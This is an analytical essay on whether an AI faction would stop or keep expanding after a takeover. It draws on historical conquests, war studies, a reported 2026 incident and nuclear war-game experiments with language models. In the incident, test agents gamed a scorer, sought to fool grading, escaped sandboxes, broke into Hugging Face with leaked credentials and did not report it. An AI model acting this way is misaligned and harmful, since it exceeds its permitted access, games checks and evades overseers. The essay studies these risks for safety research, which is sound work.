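No AI faction has ever won a war, so predictions about what one would do next have to rely on models and comparisons, most obviously with people. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three European commanders who conquered large territories with tiny forces in the early sixteenth century, and argues from their example that an AI with only a modest advantage over its opponents could take over the world. The three cases are also useful evidence about stopping, because Cortés and Pizarro carried on until each controlled an empire, while Afonso kept mostly to the coast. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and some details of his account need correcting.

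### Cortés and the danger of turning back

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. The governor of Cuba, Diego Velázquez, had authorised him only to explore and trade, and had tried to replace him before he sailed. Cortés could therefore expect serious trouble if he went home with little to show for the voyage. He founded the town of Veracruz and filled its council with his own supporters, who declared that he answered directly to the king. He then sent the king some treasure and disabled his remaining ships so that nobody could sail back to Cuba.

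Cortés had his first major success in November 1519, when he entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and soon took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. He might have been content to rule through Moctezuma for some time, but in 1520 a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed on the coast to arrest him. (Pánfilo de Narváez commanded it, though Kokotajlo writes that the governor led it in person.) Cortés defeated Narváez and took the survivors into his own army. While he was away, his men in the capital massacred a crowd at a festival, and the city rose against them. The Spanish fought their way out with heavy losses. Cortés returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and captured the city.

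By 1520 Cortés had very little to gain by stopping, since he would have had to face the governor without the conquest that might excuse his disobedience. Victory did excuse it, and in 1522 the king made him governor of the new colony. An AI faction would not be excused in this way unless some government was willing to shelter it in return for a share of what it took.

Cortés's soldiers gave him another reason to continue. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall stresses that the conquistadors belonged to private companies rather than a royal army on regular pay. They usually supplied their own equipment and expected a share of the proceeds. Cortés had achieved what he set out to do, but Tenochtitlan yielded much less gold than his soldiers had hoped, and many of them were still not rich. He gave many of them rights to the labour and tribute of local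 communities, and he sent captains to Michoacán, Guatemala and Honduras to look for more wealth.

Cortés's most important allies were the people of Tlaxcala, a state that the Aztecs had never conquered. Kokotajlo writes that the Spanish later betrayed their allies and broke their treaties with them, which is broadly right, but Tlaxcala did better than most. It lost its independence but kept its own local government and some valuable exemptions, which its leaders repeatedly asked the crown to respect. The Spanish still needed Tlaxcalans as soldiers and settlers on new frontiers, which probably helped Tlaxcala keep these privileges.

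### Pizarro and the latecomers

Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just won a civil war against his brother. Pizarro promised him peace, then ambushed him at the town of Cajamarca and took him hostage. Atahualpa's subjects brought a huge ransom in gold and silver, but the Spanish killed him anyway, allied with other Inca leaders and occupied the capital, Cuzco.

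The ransom made the men who had been at Cajamarca rich, and some of them went home to Spain. Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, had arrived after the ambush with about 150 more men, who received very little of the ransom. They had the most to gain from killing the hostage and marching on Cuzco. Almagro later led an expedition to Chile, found little worth taking and came back to fight the Pizarro family for Cuzco. One of Pizarro's brothers had Almagro executed in 1538, and Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro in 1541.

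A group like this becomes more ambitious over time even if no member changes his mind, because the satisfied members leave and those who want more stay. The same could happen to an alliance of dissimilar AIs. It would be less likely in a faction of identical copies, which would tend to become satisfied at the same time.

Much of the later fighting in Peru was over what the Spanish had already taken. They ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, until he escaped and started a rebellion. He destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. Spanish rule was not secure until the last Inca stronghold fell in 1572, 40 years after Pizarro's men captured an earlier emperor in an afternoon.

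### Afonso and the ports

In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to dominate Indian Ocean trade by seizing its most important ports. He captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, and usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He failed to take Aden in 1513, so he never closed the Red Sea to his competitors, and he secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515. Kokotajlo's claim that Afonso had completed the plan by 1513 therefore overstates his success.

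Portugal had little more than a million people, far too few to rule India. Its advantage was in ships and naval guns, which were useless far from the sea. Most of the money was also in the ports, where officials could collect customs duties and sell passes to merchant ships without governing anyone inland. So the Portuguese had strong reasons to stop at the coast, since expanding inland would have been much harder and much less profitable.

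Even this limited aim led to more than one attack. Merchants could avoid paying Portugal by using a port it didn't control, so each port was worth more if Afonso also held the others. The Portuguese also didn't always keep to their limited aim. In the 1590s they tried to conquer all of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, and by 1658 the Dutch had taken all their possessions there.

### Why Bismarck stopped

In the summer of 1866, Prussia and Austria fought over which of them would dominate Germany. Weisiger (2013) notes in *Logics of War* that one battle, at Königgrätz, settled the question, and that the war ended less than two months after it started. The Prussian king and some of his generals wanted to press on towards Vienna and take Austrian territory. The prime minister, Otto von Bismarck, talked the king out of it. Bismarck worried that France or Russia would intervene, and he wanted Austria as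 a friend later.

Prussia did annex Hanover and several smaller German states, so it stopped expanding in only one direction. In 1870–71 Bismarck fought France, united the rest of Germany under Prussia, and took Alsace and part of Lorraine. The annexation made France a lasting enemy. He then described Germany as satisfied and spent most of the next two decades building alliances to keep France isolated, although he acquired some colonies in Africa and the Pacific.

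Bismarck stopped partly because he had wanted to control Germany, not Europe, and partly because he was deterred. He also had a secure position to fall back on, which Cortés did not. But the restraint depended on Bismarck himself. Wilhelm II dismissed him in 1890, and Germany soon began to seek a larger role in the world.

In 1991, a coalition led by the United States also stopped early. It drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and could have marched on Baghdad, but the American government decided against it, and the two sides reached a settlement. Twelve years later, under a different president, the United States invaded Iraq and took Baghdad.

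### Japan and the oil embargo

Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937. By 1941 it held large parts of the country but could not force the Chinese to surrender. The war used up oil and other materials that Japan bought mostly from the United States. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina that July, the Americans cut off the oil.

The United States would restore Japan's oil supply only if Japan withdrew completely from China. Japan could instead seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, but its leaders feared that this would bring the Americans into the war. They decided to attack the Philippines and the American fleet at Pearl Harbor as well.

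Japan's leaders were not confident of winning. The American economy was more than five times the size of Japan's. Weisiger quotes Admiral Yamamoto warning the prime minister that Japan would do well for six months or a year, but that he had "no confidence" if the war lasted two or three years. Yet almost all the leaders agreed that American terms would eventually reduce Japan to a third-rate power. According to a September policy document, if Japan made concessions, the United States would grow stronger and demand more. Japan's oil reserves were shrinking, so fighting at once seemed better than waiting.

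Japan's earlier conquests increased its need for imported oil but did not supply that oil. After running short, Japan expanded its aims to removing all British, American and Dutch influence from East Asia, because anything less would have left it vulnerable to another embargo.

The oil embargo on Japan suggests that cutting off an AI faction's supplies would weaken it but also give it a reason to attack before they ran out. Japan had enough stored oil to plan a war and fight for many months, but a data centre usually has only a few days of generator fuel. Cutting the power would therefore leave the faction much less time to act than gradually restricting its chips and spare parts.

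### The causes compared

Ambition, security, resources, rivals and domestic pressure all affected these decisions, but none of them always worked in favour of expansion.

| Cause | A case where it favoured going on | A case where it favoured stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | Cortés and Pizarro wanted whole empires | Portugal's king mainly wanted control of trade |
| Security | Cortés feared arrest, and Japan feared decline | Bismarck feared French or Russian intervention |
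| Resources | Japan needed oil | Portugal had too few people to rule India |
| Rivals | Almagro wanted a prize to match Pizarro's | Spaniards in Peru spent years fighting each other |
| Domestic pressure | Cortés's soldiers wanted their rewards | French opposition limited a war with Turkey in 1919–21 |

Ambition better explains why Cortés and Pizarro set out than why they kept going. Cortés took his greatest risks after the governor had tried to arrest him, and Japan took its greatest risk after the embargo. Portugal and Prussia could stop and still keep most of what they valued. Five cases are too few to prove anything, but they fit the idea that the danger of stopping affects whether an attacker keeps going at least as much as its ambition does.

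### Small seizures of territory

Most attackers never try to conquer an empire. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) finds that attempts to conquer whole states have become rare since the Second World War, but attempts to take parts of them have been far more common than earlier studies recognised. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory, whereas they now more often seize a small area and then try to avoid a war. Political scientists call such a seizure a fait accompli, because the victim must either accept the loss or fight to reverse it.

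Altman's book *Taking Territory* extends this work to 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to a Dartmouth College summary, the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). The book argues that many wars since 1945 began when an attacker attempted a fait accompli and misjudged the response. Argentina made this mistake in 1982, when it seized the Falkland Islands from a small British garrison and found that Britain was willing to fight for them.

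The initial attack on a lightly defended data centre resembles a fait accompli. Altman finds that attackers have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison, to reduce the risk of war. He finds little evidence that an international norm against taking territory holds them back. They seem to avoid actions likely to start a war, rather than border changes in themselves. If so, the states that stopped after a small seizure were mostly deterred rather than restrained by their values, and might have taken more if they had expected to get away with it.

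Small seizures can also add up. The National Interest cites China's behaviour in the Asia-Pacific as probably the clearest evidence that faits accomplis can have large effects. An AI faction that paused after each seizure until people lost interest could expand a great deal without ever doing anything that seemed worth a war.

The motives for these seizures may be unique to people. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the economic or ethnic value of the land explains very little. They think people more often seize territory to be seen seizing it, often because military officers want to advance their careers. An AI presumably would not care about career advancement, so it would lack one common reason for attacking places of little value. It might still make a show of force to get better terms in a settlement.

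### Why a few wars become unlimited

The great majority of wars between states are short. Weisiger divides the interstate wars of roughly the past two centuries by length and by how quickly people died in battle:

| | A year or less | More than a year |
|---|---|---|
| Low intensity | 43% of wars, 2% of deaths | 18% of wars, 9% of deaths |
| High intensity | 29% of wars, 3% of deaths | 10% of wars, 86% of deaths |

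The median war lasted about four months, and most wars ended in some kind of agreement. Only 35 of the 103 wars in the data ended in conquest, even if conquest includes every case where one side overran the disputed territory.

Weisiger argues that the few wars that are both long and intense usually result from commitment problems. Battles gradually settle disagreements about strength, and if a leader is fighting for reasons the public does not share, the public eventually finds out and turns against the war. But battles do little to reassure a side that expects to become weaker. That side tends to fight on until it has won enough to be safe from its opponent's future strength, which usually requires a very large victory.

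He tests this with data on how much the relative strength of the two sides changed in the years before each war, on the assumption that a large change makes leaders fear more of the same. The following figures compare wars near the bottom and top of the range, with other factors held at typical values:

| | Small shift in power before the war | Large shift in power before the war |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | under two months | about six months |
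| Wars lasting more than a year | about 6% | more than a third |
| Wars with more than 100,000 battle deaths | well under 1% | about 10% |

The result holds across many ways of measuring the shift and selecting the wars. But it is not statistically significant without the control variables, and a past change in power is only indirect evidence of what leaders feared. An AI's strength could change far more quickly than any state's, which suggests that a war with an AI faction would be unusually hard to settle, though this extrapolates well beyond the data.

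A few of these wars become fights to the death. Weisiger thinks this usually happens in stages:

1. A state that fears decline attacks another state to prevent it.
2. The victim never intended to do what the attacker feared, so it dismisses the attacker's explanation as an excuse.
3. It concludes that the attacker is aggressive by nature and would break any agreement.
4. It therefore refuses to accept anything less than unconditional surrender.

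The American response to Pearl Harbor followed this pattern. Many Americans concluded that the Japanese must be insane, and the US government refused to negotiate. Russia reacted differently in the Crimean War of the 1850s, which Britain fought to keep Russia away from Constantinople. The Russians did want Constantinople, so they understood why the British were fighting and remained open to talks throughout.

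If this theory is right, people who had been planning to shut an AI down would be less likely to see it as aggressive by nature, because its attack would look like self-defence. People would find an attack much harder to understand if the AI had wrongly believed they were about to destroy it. Once they had demanded its unconditional surrender, even a faction that wanted to stop might see no point in doing so.

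Such demands do not always last. After Iraq invaded in 1980, Iran refused for years to make peace with Saddam Hussein's government. It accepted a ceasefire in 1988, apparently because it had realised it could not win. There is little evidence about what Iran's leaders said in private, so their reasons are uncertain.

### Whether expansion pays

Political scientists disagree about whether states are right to keep expanding. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer argues that we should expect great powers to seek as much power as they can get. No world government protects them, and they can never be certain what other states intend, so the safest position is to be much stronger than everyone nearby. A great power that passed up a safe chance to gain more would be risking its survival. He does not expect states to attack all the time, since they also consider the downsides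 and may wait years for an opportunity. He also thinks the oceans make it almost impossible for any state to conquer the whole world.

Jack Snyder argues in *Myths of Empire* (1991) that expansion beyond a certain point usually makes a great power less secure. Other states become alarmed and join forces against it, and the new territories cost more to hold than they are worth. He attributes the mistake to domestic politics. The army might want one war, the navy another, and some industries a protected market abroad. They support each other's plans and persuade the public that conquest will make the country safer. The country then takes on more enemies than any one of these groups would have chosen.

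Mearsheimer cites a count of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980 in which the side that started the war won 39, or 62%. This suggests that attacking often succeeds, but if each war were independent of the last, a state that started three would win all three only about 24% of the time. Attempts to dominate a whole region have succeeded less often. Mearsheimer counts five, by France under Napoleon, Germany before each world war, Japan and the United States, and only the United States succeeded.

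Snyder's view explains these failures more convincingly, although for a state that did not mind the risk, success might have been valuable enough to justify trying despite poor odds. Both theories still imply that a well-informed state would stop when its next conquest was likely to create a coalition too strong for it.

Mearsheimer's reasons for insecurity apply to an AI faction at least as well as to a state, and oceans would not stop software from spreading. The opposing coalitions Snyder describes could stop the faction, but his explanation of why states ignore that danger applies less well to a single AI with no army or navy to satisfy. A single AI might recognise when to stop better than Japan did. A union of dissimilar AIs could have the same trouble as Japan if each member agreed to another's attack in return for support for its own.

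### How far the comparison holds

Famous conquerors are not a representative sample of commanders who won a first victory. Suppose 100 commanders each win a small first victory. Eighty keep what they have taken and stop, while the other 20 try to conquer an empire and 4 succeed. Most people later hear only of those 4, all of whom kept going, even though 80 of the 100 stopped.

Kokotajlo replies to the charge of cherry-picking that three such conquerors from the same small region, within a few decades, cannot be a coincidence, and that the Spanish and Portuguese had few failures. The first point is good reason to think the conquerors had a real advantage, but it is weaker evidence about how many people with the same advantage chose to stop. There were also more failures than he implies. Narváez took an expedition to Florida in 1528, and only four of the roughly 300 men who marched inland reached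 Mexico. Chinese fleets defeated Portuguese squadrons in 1521 and 1522. The three cases therefore make continued expansion look more common and more successful than it was, so they overstate how likely an AI would be to keep expanding.

Disease also greatly helped the conquerors in the Americas. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, probably with Narváez's men, and killed Moctezuma's successor before the final siege. An epidemic had apparently killed the Inca emperor a few years before Pizarro arrived, which set off the civil war between his sons. After readers objected that he had neglected this, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he removed the limit after reading three long histories. He points out that neither plague nor civil war helped Afonso. This reasonably supports the claim that small forces can win, but Afonso, unlike Cortés and Pizarro, did not try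 to conquer the interior. An AI faction facing healthy and organised opponents would have more reason to stop than Cortés or Pizarro did, unless it could start an epidemic itself.

The deaths also gave the Spanish a reason to expand that an AI would lack. On the Caribbean islands they forced local people to work, and so many died that the colonists went elsewhere for slaves. The 1517 voyage that brought them to Yucatán was partly a slaving expedition. An AI that captured a data centre would not lose the computers as a result, so it would not have to keep replacing them as the colonists replaced their workers.

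News now travels much faster, which makes an AI more likely to stop. Pizarro seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa 13 years after Cortés seized Moctezuma, and there is no sign that Atahualpa had heard about it. If an AI seized one data centre, the owners of others would probably hear about it within hours. The AI could then seize more only if it could attack many places at once or exploit a weakness that nobody could repair quickly.

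Human conquerors also tire and die. Alexander the Great turned back from India in 326 BC because his exhausted army would not go further, and he died three years later. Timur, who had conquered much of western and central Asia, died in 1405 on his way to invade China. An AI would not grow old, so it is less likely to stop for these reasons and could wait much longer before attacking again. Twenty years of peace would have been good evidence that Timur had finished expanding, but it would be much weaker evidence that an AI had.

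Conquerors depend on their followers, who may hold them back, like Alexander's soldiers, or push them on, like Cortés's. If an AI worked through copies of itself that shared its goals and wanted no reward, it would have no tired soldiers or voters to make it stop, and no disappointed captains who needed new provinces. This would probably make a determined AI less likely to stop and an easily satisfied one more likely to. Copies would also make it much easier for the AI to hold what it had taken. The Portuguese could not spare the men to occupy India, but an AI with enough computers could put a copy in charge of every building it captured. It would still need robots or people to guard the buildings.

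Finally, most people have limited wants, and wealth and safety are often enough to satisfy them. The men who went home from Cajamarca had no reason to conquer a second empire. An AI with a satiable goal could also stop, while one with an insatiable goal would have less reason to stop than any of those men. But some people keep going even after they become rich. By 1529 Cortés was a marquis with enormous estates, yet he kept paying for voyages into the Pacific, and in 1535 he led one himself and tried to found a colony in Baja California.

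## What AI systems have done in real intrusions and simulated crises

Human conquerors are only an indirect guide to AI, but there is now some direct evidence. In 2026, AI agents (language models that work through a task by running commands and reading the results) escaped from their tests and broke into other organisations' computers, which shows how far agents go beyond a limited task. Researchers have also run war games in which language models play the leaders of countries, and these show how models treat an enemy.

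The July attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, is the best case to study because OpenAI and outside investigators both published long reports on it. It was not an isolated case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation, has recorded 44 cases of misconduct by leading companies' agents, such as going against what users wanted, escaping from tests and inventing results. But those cases vary widely, and inventing a result is far less serious than taking over a server.

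### From a test to an attack

In early July OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to read a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. The company had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking so it could measure everything the models could do.

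Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' work and the messages the agents sent each other. About 95% of the agents involved ran a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public one. The main events were:

1. On 8 July, agents that could not solve their tasks began leaving messages for each other on a server that OpenAI provided for downloading software. Agents also used the server to reach the internet.
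2. Within hours, agents on this message board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it.
3. They believed that an automatic scorer would read the records of their work and reject a flag they had not earned. Over the next two days, many of them looked for ways to fool it.
4. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board.
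5. Early on 11 July, the same agent got private data out of a Hugging Face server. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on one.
6. By early on 12 July, agents had administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's systems.

About 1,200 agents used the message board during this period, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says that agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from one server to controlling several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Along the way, they used an account belonging to a customer of another company to store stolen data, and they took over a program belonging to a customer of a different company to relay their traffic.

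The first success attracted new attackers. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files, and the share soon passed 90%. This gives some support to the idea that each gain makes the next more likely, although here the gain not only gave the attackers more power but also changed what other agents thought was worth doing.

### Why a small task kept growing

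The agents' goal was to read a short string of characters, the flag, which is about as limited as a goal can be. None of them needed the goal of taking over all of Hugging Face, because each step looked useful for completing the one before it. An agent that could not get the flag sought help, and the helpers found a flag but judged that it might not count. They then tried to find out how the scorer worked, and Hugging Face might have had records that showed this.

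The agents' doubt was mistaken because, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer did not read their records. An agent could therefore have got full marks by submitting the flag it had calculated, and most of the expansion happened after the agents had what they needed. This resembles Bostrom's example of an AI that keeps recounting its paperclips, but his AI is nearly certain it has succeeded and has little to gain by checking. The agents thought they would probably fail, and they could not find out how the scorer worked until they had submitted an answer and their run had ended.

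The two reports describe the motive for the attack differently. OpenAI writes that its agents were trying to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most of them were more interested in the scorer. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives:

| Motive the agent expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
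| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail and found the first two motives hard to separate. The difference matters because a search for one particular answer ends once an agent finds it, but a search for anything that might help with the scorer has no obvious end. The agent that first ran commands on a Hugging Face server and then helped direct the attack had no clear plan for using what it found. It acted on the chance that earlier records would contain something new and that it could help others.

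Two-thirds of these agents sought equipment or credentials that would be useful for many purposes. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts this, and the agents had no large final goal that would explain it. But they sought access for a job that would be over in days, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they would have kept accumulating it for years.

The agents also began to help one another. Many shared discoveries that could not improve their own results, and some risked their own tasks to run experiments for the group. This made their goal larger, because an agent that is helping hundreds of others still has work to do after it finds its own flag, as long as any of them is stuck.

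### Agents with something to lose

One agent was close to submitting its answer when it considered tampering with the scoring process. It was more than 90% confident that the flag it had calculated was right. Tampering would help only if the flag was wrong, which it put at less than 5%, and it thought the risk of ruining its result might be over 20%. It decided not to tamper and deleted a tool it had already set up to gather information about the scorer.

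Another agent still had a very large budget of computing time, but it believed that the scorer would reject whatever it did because its records already showed a flag it had not earned. Other agents urged it to end its run early in an experiment that might help them learn more. It hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

The two agents behaved much as the bounded utility function predicts. The one near the top of its scale turned down a small gain because it had a lot to lose, and the other, near the bottom, accepted a gamble that destroyed its chances. But these are two cases out of about 1,300, and AI systems picked out many of the passages the investigators read, so the cases illustrate the theory but are only a weak test of it.

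OpenAI's figures suggest that the hopeless position was the more important factor. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever answered correctly, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one outside it. An accepted way to report a task as impossible might have removed most of the pressure to expand, and it would have taken far less work than guarding every server the agents might try.

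OpenAI also found that an agent could become more likely to join the message board when it was allowed to do more reasoning. With less reasoning, an agent might have failed and stopped before it thought of looking for help. OpenAI had trained its research model in a way that rewarded persistence, so the model rarely gave up on a task.

### Agents that held back

Agents often recognised that they were acting outside their task, and occasionally this changed what they did. One concluded that another agent's activity on Hugging Face was malicious and stayed out of the attack. A second could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, though it kept using stolen credentials to look around.

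In another case, an agent found that it could send email from a system the group had broken into. It considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask politely for access, and asked the message board for consent. A second agent refused because emailing a real researcher under false pretences would be social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The first agent did not send the email. The second agent had earlier found the Hugging Face credentials and first used them to extract private data.

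These agents had prohibitions against deceiving a person by email but not against breaking into a company. A faction with values like these might spare people one kind of harm while continuing to expand.

Most agents that raised an ethical objection carried on anyway. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents seem to have found the attack more acceptable because hundreds of others were already involved. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct they saw, and none of them did. They did not investigate whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances.

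Hugging Face took a fairly mild view of the agents' conduct. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write the company's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious while it mapped what it could do. In the terms used earlier, the agents expanded a great deal but escalated less. They moved from reading data to running their own software, and on 13 July they altered some of Hugging Face's private code, but the changes never reached its live service.

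### What ended the intrusions

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several related episodes in OpenAI's systems in 2026:

| Period | First unauthorised step | How far the agents went | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | An agent tried to reach the internet for files it needed | Agents left each other notes, reached the internet and used other people's Hugging Face credentials | Agents were still exchanging notes in late June |
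| 26 June to 5 July | Agents took administrator control of the software server | They created an account to keep that control and ran their own commands | Their activity overloaded the server, and OpenAI took it offline |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents left messages for each other and reached the internet | They broke into Hugging Face and used two other companies' customers to do it | Most agents stopped at once, and Hugging Face locked out the rest |
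| 19 to 20 July | Agents broke out of the software server's isolated environment | They gained control of part of OpenAI's own research computers | An alarm led OpenAI to stop the test |

In the three later episodes, something outside the agents ended the activity. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents on the message board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them, because the agents had not expected to run out of budget then.

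The agent that had organised much of the work on fooling the scorer was a partial exception. It hoped that Hugging Face's machines might also run the programs that agents had to break into for the test. When others found no connection, it seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face, though it had not got what it wanted. On 13 July, as the remaining agents were losing access to Hugging Face, they went back to attacking OpenAI's software server and obtained administrator access to it. An attacker that loses interest in one target, or loses access to it, can move on to another.

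People also had earlier chances to stop the activity. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and OpenAI's staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test but advised that the test could continue. After the server failed, OpenAI replaced it, wiped the old messages and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built a new message board. OpenAI had trained its research model while agents were using the first board, which may be why they rebuilt it so quickly. Removing the server had stopped the agents, but it had not changed what later copies of the model would do when they got stuck.

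On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model regained administrator access without repeating the first intrusion, in which they had taken no part. They found and used digital keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI then removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and later that month it stopped all training and use of the research model. An attack by AI agents can therefore continue after the agents that started it are gone, if other agents find and use their tools.

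### How the agents responded to being stopped

The argument that stopping is dangerous assumes the AI wants to avoid shutdown. These agents didn't behave much like that. They took much more care to preserve access and information than to preserve themselves. Some accepted experiments that other agents warned would permanently end their runs, and others spent their last hours passing on notes to agents with more time left.

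The agents also didn't treat Hugging Face as an enemy. When their credentials stopped working, one agent considered making new ones, found that it lacked permission and waited. Another thought the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover. A third told the message board that this line of work was dead. None of the three tried to punish Hugging Face or stop it from shutting them out again.

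This is mildly reassuring, because it means agents can expand widely without automatically fighting to survive. But an agent has little reason to defend a run that will end in a few days anyway. An AI with a goal that lasted for years would have more reason to resist, and so might one that understood why it was losing access. The agents also faced locks and security software, not people who made threats or offered terms, so we can't tell from the intrusion whether a faction would accept a settlement.

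The setting probably made the expansion more likely than it would be in ordinary use. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its standard product instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym by more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence that instructions can prevent an initial attack, but weaker evidence about what happens afterwards, because a faction that had seized computers for itself could choose its own instructions.

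### Language models as leaders at war

The intrusions harmed real companies, but nobody was fighting back. War games are limited in a different way, because the model faces an enemy but its actions have no real consequences.

In the best-known early study, from 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in simulations with eight nations. All five escalated, though the models are now very old and the scenarios were simple. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) summarised the study in a policy brief.

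A more recent and much longer test, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war.

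In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the enemy's homeland. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear attack, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war happened only three times.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minor one to surrender, and no model ever chose one. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting line, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

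Payne suggests that training may have taught the models how to escalate but not how to give in, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation. The design of the games may also have discouraged concessions, since every game ended with a winner, and a leader who conceded got no treaty in return. If so, the result is better evidence of what models do in a contest than of whether they would reject a deal. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) includes scenarios about arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which give a model more opportunity to show restraint.

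Payne also examined whether models stopped at the right time after an advance, and found that they pressed forward more often than they consolidated their gains. Claude took the danger of overreaching into account most clearly. In one game where it was ahead on territory, it kept up conventional military pressure because a nuclear threat might have provoked a miscalculation. It avoided escalating but still chose to keep expanding.

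The models did observe some limits, as the theory of limited war would predict. According to King's College London, where Payne is a professor, GPT-5.2 restricted its nuclear strikes to military targets and avoided population centres. All three models treated the step from nuclear use to all-out war as especially serious. They were much less reluctant to move from conventional to nuclear weapons, which no government has done since 1945.

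To simulate accidents, Payne's game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, which makes the models look somewhat more aggressive than they were. This happened at least once in 86% of the games and started two of the three all-out wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen an extreme step short of total war. Gemini deliberately started the third.

### What deadlines changed

Nine of Payne's games had no stated deadline, and 12 did. Leaving out the games that a model played against itself, the wins were:

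| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when games had a deadline. It rarely used nuclear weapons in games without one, even as its position slowly got worse, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear attack on the 19th, just before the end. In another, Claude was close to victory on the 11th of 12 turns and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

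The sample is small. If deadlines made no difference and GPT-5.2's six wins were spread at random among its 12 games, all six would fall in the deadline games about 3% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though less unlikely than 3% suggests, because GPT-5.2 was singled out after the fact as the most striking of three models. A bigger problem is that Payne did not run the same scenarios with and without deadlines. The deadline scenarios included fear of a first strike and the survival of a regime, which could have made a model more aggressive even without a deadline.

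Even so, the change is what one would expect if the danger of stopping affects the decision to escalate. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 could lose ground and still possibly recover later. As the deadline approached, holding back meant certain defeat, and a nuclear gamble could hardly make the outcome worse. Japan's leaders reasoned similarly in 1941, when their oil was running out.

The games also show that it is risky to conclude a faction has stopped because it is quiet. Over many turns, opponents had gathered good evidence that GPT-5.2 was restrained, but that evidence misled them because the circumstances had changed.

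### Following the script

Models in a simulated crisis are at least partly following the game's instructions. In his scenarios about rising and declining powers, Payne told the models that the opportunity might not come again, and he reports that they reasoned about windows of opportunity in every one of those games. Claude cited its role as the aggressor and the instruction about the opportunity as reasons for threatening a strategic strike. This does not show that the models would have thought of these reasons without being given them.

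The script may also partly explain the models' characters. Gemini often described unpredictability as a deliberate strategy, but Payne had told the models that one of the two countries' leaders was unpredictable. The script can't explain everything, however, because GPT-5.2 played under the same rules and never presented unpredictability as a strategy. The models seem to have different tendencies, which the assigned role then strengthens or suppresses.

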